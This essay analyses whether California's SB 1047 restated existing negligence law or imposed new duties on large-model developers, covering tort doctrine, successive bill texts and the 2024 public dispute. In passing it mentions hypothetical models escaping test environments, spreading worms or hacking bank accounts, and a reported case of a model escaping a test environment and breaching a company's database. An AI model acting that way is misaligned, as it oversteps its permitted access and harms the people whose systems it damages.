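# Was SB 1047 ordinary negligence law or a new burden on AI developers?

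## What California negligence law required before the bill

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and several legal scholars argued that the bill mostly wrote down a duty that already existed under tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully harmed them. Opponents answered that the written duty was new, that the state's Attorney General would gain the power to sue before anyone was harmed, and that developers would face a different risk of litigation. Who was right depends partly on the version of the bill, which legislators rewrote several times, and partly on what negligence law already required. Negligence is the tort of injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care when one has a duty to take it.

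Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of cloud computing at market prices to train. It also applied to companies that trained someone else's covered model further, known as fine-tuning, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. These thresholds were based on size and cost, regardless of what the model could do.

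The catastrophes in view had their own definition. A "critical harm" was one of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
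- other harms of comparable gravity to public safety.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

None of these definitions existed in negligence law, which has no size threshold or list of catastrophes. A person who sues for negligence in California must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

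### Duty

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward others. In California it comes from *Civil Code section 1714*, a statute dating from 1872, which makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause to others by "want of ordinary care or skill" ("want" here means lack) in managing their property or person. The section applies to all trades and technologies. Legislators wrote an explicit exception under which a social host who serves alcohol is generally not liable for what a drunken guest does afterwards, but they wrote none for software or AI. They also added a sentence to rule out an exemption for the design, distribution and marketing of firearms.

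Legislative staff treated section 1714 as background to SB 1047 from early on. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill for the hearing of 2 April 2024, described the existing law that the bill would add to in three entries. Two concerned the state's Department of Technology, and the other was section 1714(a).

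Courts can still make their own exceptions, and the leading case on how they do so is the California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a cracked porcelain faucet handle broke in his hand and severed tendons and a nerve. By his account, she had known about the crack for two weeks and had not warned him. Older law sorted visitors into classes, and social guests generally had to accept the premises as they found them. The court abandoned these classes and held that Section 1714 was the rule, and that judges should depart from it only where public policy clearly supports an exception.

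*Rowland* also listed the factors judges weigh when a defendant asks for an exception. Three concern foreseeability: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury. The others concern policy: the moral blame attached to the conduct, the aim of preventing future harm, the burden a duty would place on the defendant, the consequences of that duty for the community, and the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance.

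A judge applies these factors to a whole category of conduct and leaves the particular defendant's behavior to the jury. The California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) shows that this categorical approach can determine the outcome. Patients with HIV who had suffered kidney, bone or tooth injuries while taking a drug sued its manufacturer. They conceded that the drug was not defective, but alleged that the company had held back a safer alternative to protect its profits. The court concluded that drug makers in general could not know from early trials that a new drug was safer than an old one, and that too many uncertain events (later trials, regulatory approval, a doctor's choice of prescription) stood between the delay and the injury. Even if drug makers owed some broader duty of care, the *Rowland* factors called for an exception.

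Foreseeability looks like the stronger ground for someone suing a developer of large AI models. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), written while the bill was pending, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that expert warnings about misuse, and the companies' own acknowledgment of it, would tend to make such harm foreseeable. They thought it plausible that existing tort law would hold the developer liable in each of three examples. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the company's test environment and damages machines worldwide. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking its potential for misuse, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

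A negligence claim is stronger when the worm escapes from the laboratory than in the last example, where a criminal's own choice comes between the company and the damage. Courts have sometimes refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for what buyers do with their guns. Whether developers had a duty to prevent misuse by others became a main point of dispute in the summer of 2024. The effect of the policy factors is also harder to predict. A court might give real weight to the harm of slowing a useful technology, and it was unclear in 2024 whether the leading developers carried insurance for such risks. On the other hand, the California Supreme Court in *Gilead* treated knowing of a hidden danger and profiting from a risk one has created as grounds for moral blame, and an injured person could well allege both against a developer that had seen warning signs.

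Throughout the debate on SB 1047, California courts were still considering how far the duty of care extended. Earlier in 2024, a Court of Appeal had allowed the HIV patients' claim to go ahead, reasoning that a manufacturer's duty can extend beyond selling products free of defects. The California Supreme Court agreed on 1 May to review that ruling in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024). It did not decide the case until August 2026, when it expressed "substantial doubt" about the wider duty without finally settling the point. A lawyer advising an AI company in mid-2024 could therefore be confident that section 1714 applied by default, but much less confident about how far it reached if a court treated a model as a manufactured product.

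Commentators with different views of regulation agreed that AI developers could be liable without new legislation. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, looked back on the debate's confusion about liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) and wrote that AI did not need new legislation to be subject to liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls for stronger regulation, describes ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

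### Breach

A defendant who owes a duty breaches it by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. As Fathom, an AI governance organization, explains in a discussion of developers' duties, not all risky conduct is negligent, and defendants are liable only for taking objectively unreasonable risks.

A common way to judge whether a risk was unreasonable is to compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of this test in a 1947 federal case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with no attendant on board. He treated a precaution as required when its burden, B, is less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. California judges instruct jurors to ask what a reasonably careful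 person would have done, without giving them the formula. Comparing burden and risk is one way for lawyers to argue about the answer.

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, enough to put it above SB 1047's thresholds. Before release, the developer could pay $20 million to test whether an outsider could use the model to attack power and water systems, which would let it fix any problems the test found. Without the test, there is a 3% chance of an attack that injures people and wrecks equipment, causing $1 billion in losses. The test would reduce that chance to 0.5%.

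| | Chance of the attack | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Without the test | 3% | $30 million |
| With the test | 0.5% | $5 million |
| Difference | 2.5 points | $25 million |

The test costs $20 million and prevents $25 million in expected harm, so a developer that skips it looks careless. The developer saves $20 million but leaves other people to bear the larger expected loss. The $200 million cost of training isn't part of this comparison, though a jury might well notice that the test would have added only 10% to it.

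The result depends on the numbers. If the test had lowered the risk only to 1.5%, it would have saved $15 million at a cost of $20 million, and the developer could defend its decision. Burdens other than the price of the test also count. If the test delays release by some months, the developer can point to lost revenue and to the benefits users would have gone without. Ramakrishnan regards negligence law's ability to consider benefits to outsiders as one of its advantages over stricter rules. In a real case nobody would know the probabilities, so each side would call experts to say what a sensible developer should have estimated before release. Many of those experts would come from a small field with close ties to the companies, a problem that van der Merwe and colleagues raise about the whole system.

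They also point out that a developer that runs the test, learns of a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, so fear of liability may discourage testing. The formula only partly solves this problem. Failing to investigate can itself be careless, as in the invented case, but an injured person has to prove, without the results, that an investigation would have been worth its cost.

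Industry custom helps to fill the gap. If every comparable developer runs a misuse test of this kind, a jury will struggle to see why one company did not, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe departure from safety standards and best practices as strongly probative of negligence. Custom does not settle the matter, however, because a whole industry can be careless. Hand gave the standard illustration in 1932, in a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held these owners liable. An AI company therefore could not defeat a claim merely by showing that its rivals skipped the test too, though jurors may treat compliance with the usual practice as a sign of reasonable care. In 2024 there was little established custom, because only a handful of companies were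 building the largest models and their safety practices were still taking shape.

### Causation and damage

An injured person must prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Carelessness is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The person must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

The invented case meets the causation requirement. If a thousand developers in the same position all skipped the test, the attack would happen in about thirty cases. If they all ran it, the attack would happen in about five. The test would therefore prevent about 25 of the 30 attacks, or 83%, which is well above the more-likely-than-not threshold. But skipping a test can be careless even when it probably didn't cause the harm. A cheaper, $5 million test that lowers the risk from 3% to 2% would reduce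 expected harm by $10 million, so skipping it is still careless. Yet it would have prevented only ten of the thirty attacks, so an injured person with no better evidence will probably lose.

In real cases, it would also be hard to trace the harm to a particular developer. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that other companies may also have contributed to the harm, including those that fine-tuned the model or built a service on it.

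The last element is damage. The injured person, the owner of damaged property and, after a death, close relatives may sue for money. Rowland asked for his medical and hospital expenses, his lost wages, the damage to his clothing and $100,000 in general damages, which cover losses such as pain that don't come with a bill. Negligence law mostly excludes purely financial loss, a limit that mattered in the debate over what the existing duty covered. A company also cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, so for harms on the scale that SB 1047 addressed, the threat of damages may be smaller than the harm.

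A claim for damages fails if no one is hurt. In the invented case, no attack happens 97 times out of 100. A developer that skips the test and is lucky owes no compensation, although its decision was just as careless as that of a developer whose model wrecks the power station. People who worry about rare disasters consider this the weakest point of the negligence system, and it is directly relevant to the part of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before harm occurred.

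### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. In Ball's example, a neighbor whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car must pay, however well built the fence. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but they are slow to add new ones, and none had added AI development when SB 1047 was before the Legislature. They also apply it to defective products. In California, a person hurt by a badly designed product other than a prescription drug need not prove that the manufacturer was negligent. But one test for a bad design resembles negligence, because it weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative, much as the arithmetic above does. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. Even if it does, Ramakrishnan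 points out, product liability would exclude harm from models that a company uses only internally, stolen models, and many models that developers give away.

### What the dispute turned on

Before 2024, ordinary negligence was the most certain source of liability for developers of the largest models. How much SB 1047 would have added to it depends on three questions. The first is whether developers already owed a duty of care that covered catastrophic harm, including harm that someone else used their model to inflict. The second is whether the bill would have changed the content of that duty, either by requiring more than reasonable care or by spelling out steps that a jury would otherwise have had to judge case by case. The third is whether it would have changed who could enforce the duty and when, since a claim for damages has to wait for an injury.

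## February to June 2024: early versions that asked for more than reasonable care

Until August 2024, SB 1047 contained no general duty to take reasonable care. It would have required developers to complete certain steps before training a covered model and again before releasing it. A developer that missed a step would have broken the law even if its model never hurt anyone. Legislators amended the bill five times before the Senate passed it in May and twice more in June, so critics and defenders were often arguing about different versions of it.

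### Deciding before training

Under the California Legislature's text of 7 February, a developer planning a covered model first had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility that the covered model has a hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause a catastrophe on the bill's list, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and allow for what others might later do to the model, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software.

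Since the model did not exist yet, the developer had to compare it with other models. The developer could make the determination if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or lower than a model that already had a determination. The developer then had to certify its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

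A developer that could not make the determination could still go ahead, but it had to do much more. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and adopt a written safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, it needed reasonable safeguards against anyone using the model to cause a critical harm. It also had to "refrain" from training or releasing the model if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained.

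By the California Legislature's text of 16 April, legislators had made the determination optional by changing "shall" to "may", and had renamed it the "limited duty exemption". A developer that qualified was exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith was still in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

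The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, called the arrangement a "catch-22", arguing that a developer had to train a model to find out what it could do but could not train it until it had ruled out the danger. In April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff answered that the developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. They expected that most developers could not, and would train under a protocol instead. The staff were right about the wording, but they also conceded that the bill's language was "arguably overly vague", partly because so many definitions used the word "reasonable", which is familiar from tort law.

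Negligence law does not require a developer to decide or write anything before it starts training. Under the early text, a developer that began training with neither an exemption nor a protocol would have been in breach immediately.

### What "reasonable assurance" meant

The February text required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, either the model would have no hazardous capability or the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. So even a developer that never sought the exemption had to meet a demanding standard. The Senate staff's answer to the Chamber did not address this.

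By June legislators had also put "reasonable assurance" into the exemption and defined it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the 18 June hearing, reproduces the 5 June text with the committee's changes. Under the definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

| Text | To escape most duties, a developer needed | Otherwise, its protocol had to give |
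|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 16 April | to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | reasonable assurance of no hazardous capability, or of safeguards that would prevent critical harm |
| 5 June | reasonable assurance of no hazardous capability | the same as before |
| Committee amendments, June | (no exemption available) | reasonable assurance of no "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |

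The bill's definition of "reasonable assurance" did not require certainty, but it also did not specify how much confidence was enough. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence in a company's accounts. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, while reasonable assurance concerns the result and how confident the developer could be in it.

The two standards can give different answers. Suppose the misuse test in the previous section's invented case had cost $40 million instead of $20 million. Under reasonable care, the developer could have defended skipping it, because it would have prevented only $25 million of expected harm. Under the February text, the developer's protocol would still have had to give reasonable assurance against a $1 billion attack on power and water systems, which had a 3% chance of happening. The text gave no figure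 for how much risk was too much, and the developer had no obvious way to argue that the test cost too much.

The June amendments narrowed this gap. Once the protocol had to give assurance only against an "unreasonable risk", a developer could argue, as in negligence law, that a risk too costly to remove was not unreasonable. The committee also removed the exemption, reasoning that it made little sense to regulate models above a certain size as inherently risky and then fully exempt some of them. The committee was more sympathetic to the Chamber than the Senate staff had been, and agreed that asking developers to assess a model before it existed put them in an impossible position.

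Opponents often described the standard as a guarantee. In a June letter, policy groups including the Abundance Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics wrote that the exemption would require developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training began. They added that a company above the threshold would face regulation in perpetuity, while a rival that trained an equally capable model six months later, at lower cost, might face none. Negligence law would expect reasonable care from both. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for the listed harms. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who defended the bill, pointed out in *Lies and deception* that when the firm said this, the text already stated that it did not require full or practical certainty.

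Lovely was right about the June text, and the word "guarantee" overstates even the February one, which required a developer only to "reasonably" exclude the possibility. But the critics' reading had some basis. The bill at first did not define "exclude the possibility", and the requirement covered anything that anyone might later do with the model. The phrase was still undefined in April, when the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) complained that the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain".

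### Certificates, guidance and penalties

The bill placed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, inside the Department of Technology. It required developers without an exemption to send the division a certificate of compliance every year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent harm. In February, only the certificate supporting a positive safety determination was explicitly under penalty of perjury. By 16 April, the annual certificate was too. A company facing a negligence claim may have to hand over internal documents, but negligence law does not require it to write an annual account of its weaknesses.

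The Division would also advise the Attorney General on violations, charge fees and issue guidance. Developers had to "implement all covered guidance", which in February included guidance from the Division and from the federal standards agency NIST, industry best practices, and practices that experts in academia or nonprofits commonly recognized. In a negligence case such standards are only evidence of what was reasonable, but the bill required developers to comply with them. Legislators dropped the academic and nonprofit practices by 16 April, and the June committee amendments required developers only to "consider" guidance, which is much closer to how negligence law treats custom.

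The February text told the Division to draft model jury instructions for ordinary injury suits that people harmed by a model's hazardous capability might bring. The factors included how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies and whether following it might have prevented the harm. These are close to the questions about breach and causation that a negligence jury already considers. By April the instructions concerned violations of the bill instead. But legislators kept and strengthened a clause preserving people's rights under existing law.

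The penalties had much less in common with tort law. The Attorney General could seek them without showing that anyone had been harmed. The maximum was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $200 million model in the invented case, counting only computing power, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million, so a first penalty could have equaled the cost of the skipped test.

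A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A separate paragraph allowed orders for a full shutdown without this condition, although Senate and Assembly staff both described the condition as covering shutdown orders too. That paragraph also allowed damages for people who had been harmed and, by April, punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish. In tort, the injured people would usually sue for these damages themselves.

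### Would developers go to jail?

The perjury provision became the most heated part of the early dispute. In June the startup accelerator Y Combinator and about 140 AI startups signed a letter opposing the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. They warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", and said no other product faced such a liability standard. They also argued that the people who abuse AI tools should be responsible for misuse, not those who create the tools.

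Wiener had already responded in May to the point about jail. He wrote that perjury means intentionally lying to the government and that nobody is convicted of it for an honest mistake. He told Lawfare (2024) that the claim that the bill would send developers to prison was "absolutely false" and that some people at a16z had helped spread it. He returned to the subject in a July letter.

California law supports him on what perjury requires. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that a defendant must have willfully stated something they knew was false. An executive who signed a certificate after a sloppy review, believing it was accurate, would not have committed perjury, but could have faced a negligence suit if that carelessness caused a disaster. Perjury also doesn't require harm, so an executive who knowingly lied about a model that never hurt anyone could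 have gone to prison. Y Combinator's comparison with product liability was therefore wrong, since the offense was lying to the state. For the same reason, the provision was not part of ordinary tort law. The Legislature's lawyers described it in the bill's digest as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury".

Some critics made a better argument. Lengerich, who spoke for startup developers in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, said that perjury suited statements about the past and doubted that anyone could prove a forecast about a general-purpose tool. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that even leading researchers disagree about which protections are "appropriate", so developers would be swearing that they had met a requirement nobody could define. An honest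 signatory still had a good defense, but a cautious executive with private doubts might have hesitated to sign, and negligence law never puts anyone in that position. In August legislators removed the threat of perjury. The bill's final text required a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General, and its digest no longer mentioned perjury.

### Wiener's May letter and Weil's objection

On 20 May, the day before the Senate passed the bill, Wiener defended it in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He called it "light touch" regulation and listed three ideas he had rejected: automatic liability for damage, a state license to release a model, and a right for any member of the public to sue a developer over harm. He argued that the bill clarified the existing duty of reasonable care for the largest models. Developers would have to take reasonable steps to reduce catastrophic risk,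 but would not have to eliminate it.

Automatic liability and licensing would both have moved the bill further from negligence law, but letting the public sue would not have, because private suits are how negligence law normally works. Wiener left enforcement to the Attorney General, which spared developers a new kind of lawsuit but also made the bill look more like regulation and less like tort.

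Parts of Wiener's letter were more reassuring than the bill's text. He wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models", but it required developers to refrain from both if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee thought "refrain" might mean only that a developer must try not to release a dangerous model, and replaced it with a flat prohibition on release. Wiener also wrote that the state could act only against incredibly irresponsible companies or in the face of real and imminent danger. That was roughly true of the deletion orders, but not of the financial penalties.

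In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) called the bill's requirements reasonable but objected that it imposed too little liability, because developers would be liable under it only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. A developer that took them, or wrongly but reasonably claimed the exemption, would owe nothing under the bill if its model still caused a disaster. Weil argued that following the best available practice would not be enough because nobody yet knew how to make such models safe. He also thought the state would find it extremely hard to prove a lack of reasonable assurance where no one had yet thought of a better safety method. The coalition behind the June letter, by contrast, feared that "reasonable assurance" amounted to a guarantee.

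Weil wanted strict liability, under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. That rule applies when an activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even if everyone involved takes reasonable care. He argued that building a model capable of $500 million of damage fits both conditions. He also proposed compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, and penalties based on risk instead of training cost. He answered the objection that this would discourage innovation by arguing that a developer whose model did more good than harm should still be able to profit after paying for the harm.

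In the invented case, a 0.5% chance of the attack remains even if the developer pays for the $20 million test and fixes what it finds. If the attack then happens, the victims bear the $1 billion loss because the developer was not careless. That was Weil's worry, but negligence law has the same gap, so on this point his complaint supports Wiener's claim that the bill was close to existing law. Under strict liability, the developer would pay as far as its assets and insurance allowed.

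## July and early August 2024: did the liability already exist?

In the spring the two sides argued mainly about what SB 1047 would make developers do. In July 2024 they turned to the more basic question of whether people harmed by an AI model could already sue the company that built it. Wiener thought they could, and that this answered most complaints about new liability.

### Wiener's claim

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had both stressed developers' liability under the bill. On 1 July Wiener sent the two firms a *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that under long-standing tort law in most states, if not all, anyone harmed could already sue the developer of a model of any size that caused or contributed to the harm. SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and only the Attorney General could sue under it, "if and only if" a developer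 failed to test its model or take steps against catastrophic risk and a catastrophe then occurred. He called this liability "profoundly smaller" than what already existed.

Wiener told Kelsey Piper of Vox the same month that if a model harmed someone, "it'll probably be a negligence standard about whether you acted reasonably". Some critics had compared the bill to making engine manufacturers liable for car accidents. Wiener replied that manufacturers are already liable if their engine's design contributed to the crash and they were negligent. He said he had made the point about existing liability to founders, investors and large companies and had never heard a rebuttal.

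He had been more cautious in February, when he still qualified the claim with "may". In Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, he said that remedies under the common law, the law that judges make case by case, "may be available right now" against the maker of a model that caused significant harm.

The firmer version was right about the starting point. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for non-lawyers, concluded that the general duty of reasonable care applies to AI developers by default, even if legislators never write a rule for them (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024).

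But to win a lawsuit, an injured person would have to prove carelessness as well as harm, and Wiener's letter mentioned only harm. His comparison with engines also supports his case less than he supposed. In California, a person hurt by a badly designed engine does not have to prove negligence, and Wiener had told Piper earlier in the interview that strict liability was the rule for most products. His example was also an engine that fails. Nobody expects a manufacturer to pay for a bank robbery because its engine worked in the getaway car. Many of the critical harms listed in the bill, such as an attack with a biological weapon, involve a person using a working model to commit a crime.

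### "If and only if" a catastrophe occurs

Wiener's account of the bill was wrong on an important point. The Attorney General could seek financial penalties for a violation of the bill's rules, whether or not anyone was hurt. The text changed around the time he wrote, but the July version kept this power from earlier versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of 20 June and 3 July, with the next on 19 August. Only deletion orders had depended on harm, and even for those an imminent threat would have been enough.

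Other people close to the bill read it the same way. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, objected that the state could sue even if no disaster had occurred. According to The Nation (2024), Wiener himself was reluctant in August to move away from "pre-harm enforcement", so he too must have understood the bill to allow it.

In the invented case from the earlier sections, no attack happens 97 times out of 100 even if the developer skips the misuse test. On Wiener's account, the state could act only in the other three, but under the bill's text it could seek up to $20 million in each of the 100 if skipping the test broke the developer's obligations.

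Wiener was right that only the Attorney General could sue for violations of the bill, while tort law lets any injured person sue. But the bill also preserved people's existing rights to sue, so it would have added to the liability developers already faced.

He had a stronger case when he told startups that the bill was not aimed at them, though Andreessen Horowitz (2024) identified a gap in the bill in its reply of 2 August. The text at that time covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Legislators later closed the gap by adding the $10 million threshold. The firm weakened its case, however, by citing existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, as a sign that the rule would soon reach many startups. Google and Meta did not make those models by fine-tuning a covered model.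 According to Wiener's letter, no publicly released model had yet reached the 10^26 operations required to be a covered model.

### Contracts and purely financial loss

The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed the reply, which included the heading "SB 1047 creates new civil liability." He argued that existing tort law applies to developers only to a limited extent, because contracts between developers and users govern most software use. Where a contract governs, he wrote, courts bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss" (the economic loss rule).

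He cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision. A homeowner had asked his bank to change the terms of his loans, and he lost the house to foreclosure. He sued the bank for handling his requests carelessly. The court held that he could not recover in negligence, because his loss was financial and arose from his contract with the bank. A borrower and a lender can agree on who bears which financial risks, and a negligence claim would let one of them change the agreement afterward.

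None of this helps a developer whose model contributes to the deaths of strangers. They have no contract with the developer, and death is not a financial loss. The same is true of a water company whose pumps an attacker destroys. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe and colleagues had already dealt with the point in May. They wrote that a contract can sometimes limit the general duty to take care, but that the duty "is not derived from contract". A company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer's terms of service may therefore restrict what a paying customer can claim, though they cannot bind the people who live downstream of a dam that the customer attacks. (The bill would also have voided some contract terms that shifted liability.)

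The firm could have made a better argument, because California courts sometimes apply the rule between strangers too. In 2015 a gas storage well near Los Angeles began to leak, and thousands of residents left their homes for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled against them in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* because they had suffered no injury or property damage. It worried that there was no sensible way to decide which people who lose money in a regional disaster should be able to recover it.

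An attack on a power grid would cause many losses of this kind. Suppose that $600 million of the $1 billion loss in the invented case is from injuries and wrecked equipment, and $400 million is income lost by businesses that had no electricity. The developer would usually have to pay for only the first part. The misuse test lowers the chance of the attack by 2.5 percentage points, so it prevents $25 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $15 million in expected damages. A developer that counted only the damages it might owe would not spend $20 million on the test. As far as the economic loss rule limits developers' liability, it gives them less reason to be careful, which is a better argument for the bill than against it.

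The firm's strongest examples would have been ordinary financial harms, but it did not use them. Ramakrishnan, writing in 2026, argues that if an AI sales agent defrauded a customer because its developer was careless, the customer could not recover from the developer under existing negligence doctrine. He also thinks the rule might complicate a claim when a hacker uses skills learned from a model to empty someone's bank account. These are gaps in negligence law, but the bill was about mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

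### New duties and penalties

The rest of the firm's argument was stronger. The firm pointed out that the bill would require cybersecurity protections, a detailed testing protocol, annual reviews and an outside auditor, and would let the state seek penalties and shutdown orders. Negligence law imposes none of these in advance. The California Assembly committee that amended the bill in June had set the audit requirement to begin in 2028.

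| | Negligence law | SB 1047 in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | anyone injured | the Attorney General |
| What had to happen first | carelessness that caused an injury | a violation of the bill |
| Security against theft of the model | evidence of reasonable care | required |
| Written testing plan with yearly reviews | evidence of reasonable care | required |
| Outside audit | evidence of reasonable care | required from 2028 |
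| What the developer could owe | damages to the injured people | up to 10% of computing cost, or 30% for later violations |

Still, a careful developer would already have been doing much of what SB 1047 required. The RAND primer recommends that developers reduce their risk of a negligence judgment by testing models for dangerous capabilities, installing reasonably robust safeguards against misuse, monitoring the use of models they host, and investing in strong security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill would have required developers to carry out its duties on a schedule and document them, and would have made it illegal to stop.

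The firm also complained that there were no agreed standard measures of AI safety, so neither developers nor auditors would know what counted as passing. That was a fair description of the field in 2024, but a jury in a negligence case would face the same difficulty, with the added complication of judging after the disaster.

The firm's account of tort law was too narrow on one point. It objected to rules on development because a company faces strict product liability only if it sells or distributes a defective product, "not before". That is correct for product liability, but negligence covers careless conduct at any stage, including carelessness that lets a model escape during testing or be stolen. Van der Merwe and colleagues had used an escape from a test environment as a hypothetical example. Ramakrishnan describes a 2026 case in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and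 hacked into another company's database.

### When a criminal uses the model

Neither letter fully addressed the hardest question. Suppose a model helps a criminal carry out the attack on the power system, and people are injured. The criminal is liable but is likely to be in prison, abroad or unable to pay. Can the injured people recover damages from the developer, which released the model without reasonable safeguards?

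The answer depends first on how courts treat a crime that comes between a careless act and an injury, which lawyers call an "intervening cause". According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to let the crime excuse the careless party only if it was unforeseeable. According to the RAND primer, most American courts likewise now hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm, maliciously or by accident, if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. The reasoning is that if a company should have taken a precaution because of the danger of misuse, that misuse cannot excuse its failure to take it.

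California's best-known illustration is *Weirum v. RKO General*, from 1975. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, even though the teenagers had done the driving, because the contest invited reckless racing. The teenagers were not trying to hurt anyone, however, and courts are more reluctant to impose liability when the third person is a violent criminal.

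In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman who had been raped at the store where she worked argued that the shopping center should have hired security guards. The same court disagreed. It weighed foreseeability against the burden of the precaution and held that a duty as costly as hiring guards required a high degree of foreseeability, which a plaintiff could rarely prove without similar earlier crimes at the same place. The case concerned landowners, but a developer's lawyers could easily adapt it, because nobody had used an AI model to cause a mass-casualty attack when SB 1047 was before the Legislature. An injured person could answer that a precaution such as training a model to refuse certain requests is far less burdensome than months of delay, and so requires less proof of danger.

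The RAND paper described the evidence on foreseeability as mixed. The public debate about misuse and the leading companies' own precautions suggested that the danger was foreseeable, but many of the risks were new in kind and had never materialized. The paper also warned that foreseeability is a "pliable" concept and that some courts require a greater degree of it than others.

Even if a developer could foresee misuse, it may not be liable, because a court can refuse to recognize a duty for policy reasons. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driver's licenses, although some of those customers will certainly drive badly. Ramakrishnan takes this example from the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, an influential summary of court decisions. He adds that a model might teach programming so well that a beginner can rob a cryptocurrency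 wallet, or make sending email so efficient that a criminal reaches many more victims with malicious software. He thinks it implausible that a developer should owe damages merely for making either model available, because it had supplied only an ordinary useful tool. A model that helps someone design a pathogen is a different matter, and a court would have to decide where between these cases the duty begins.

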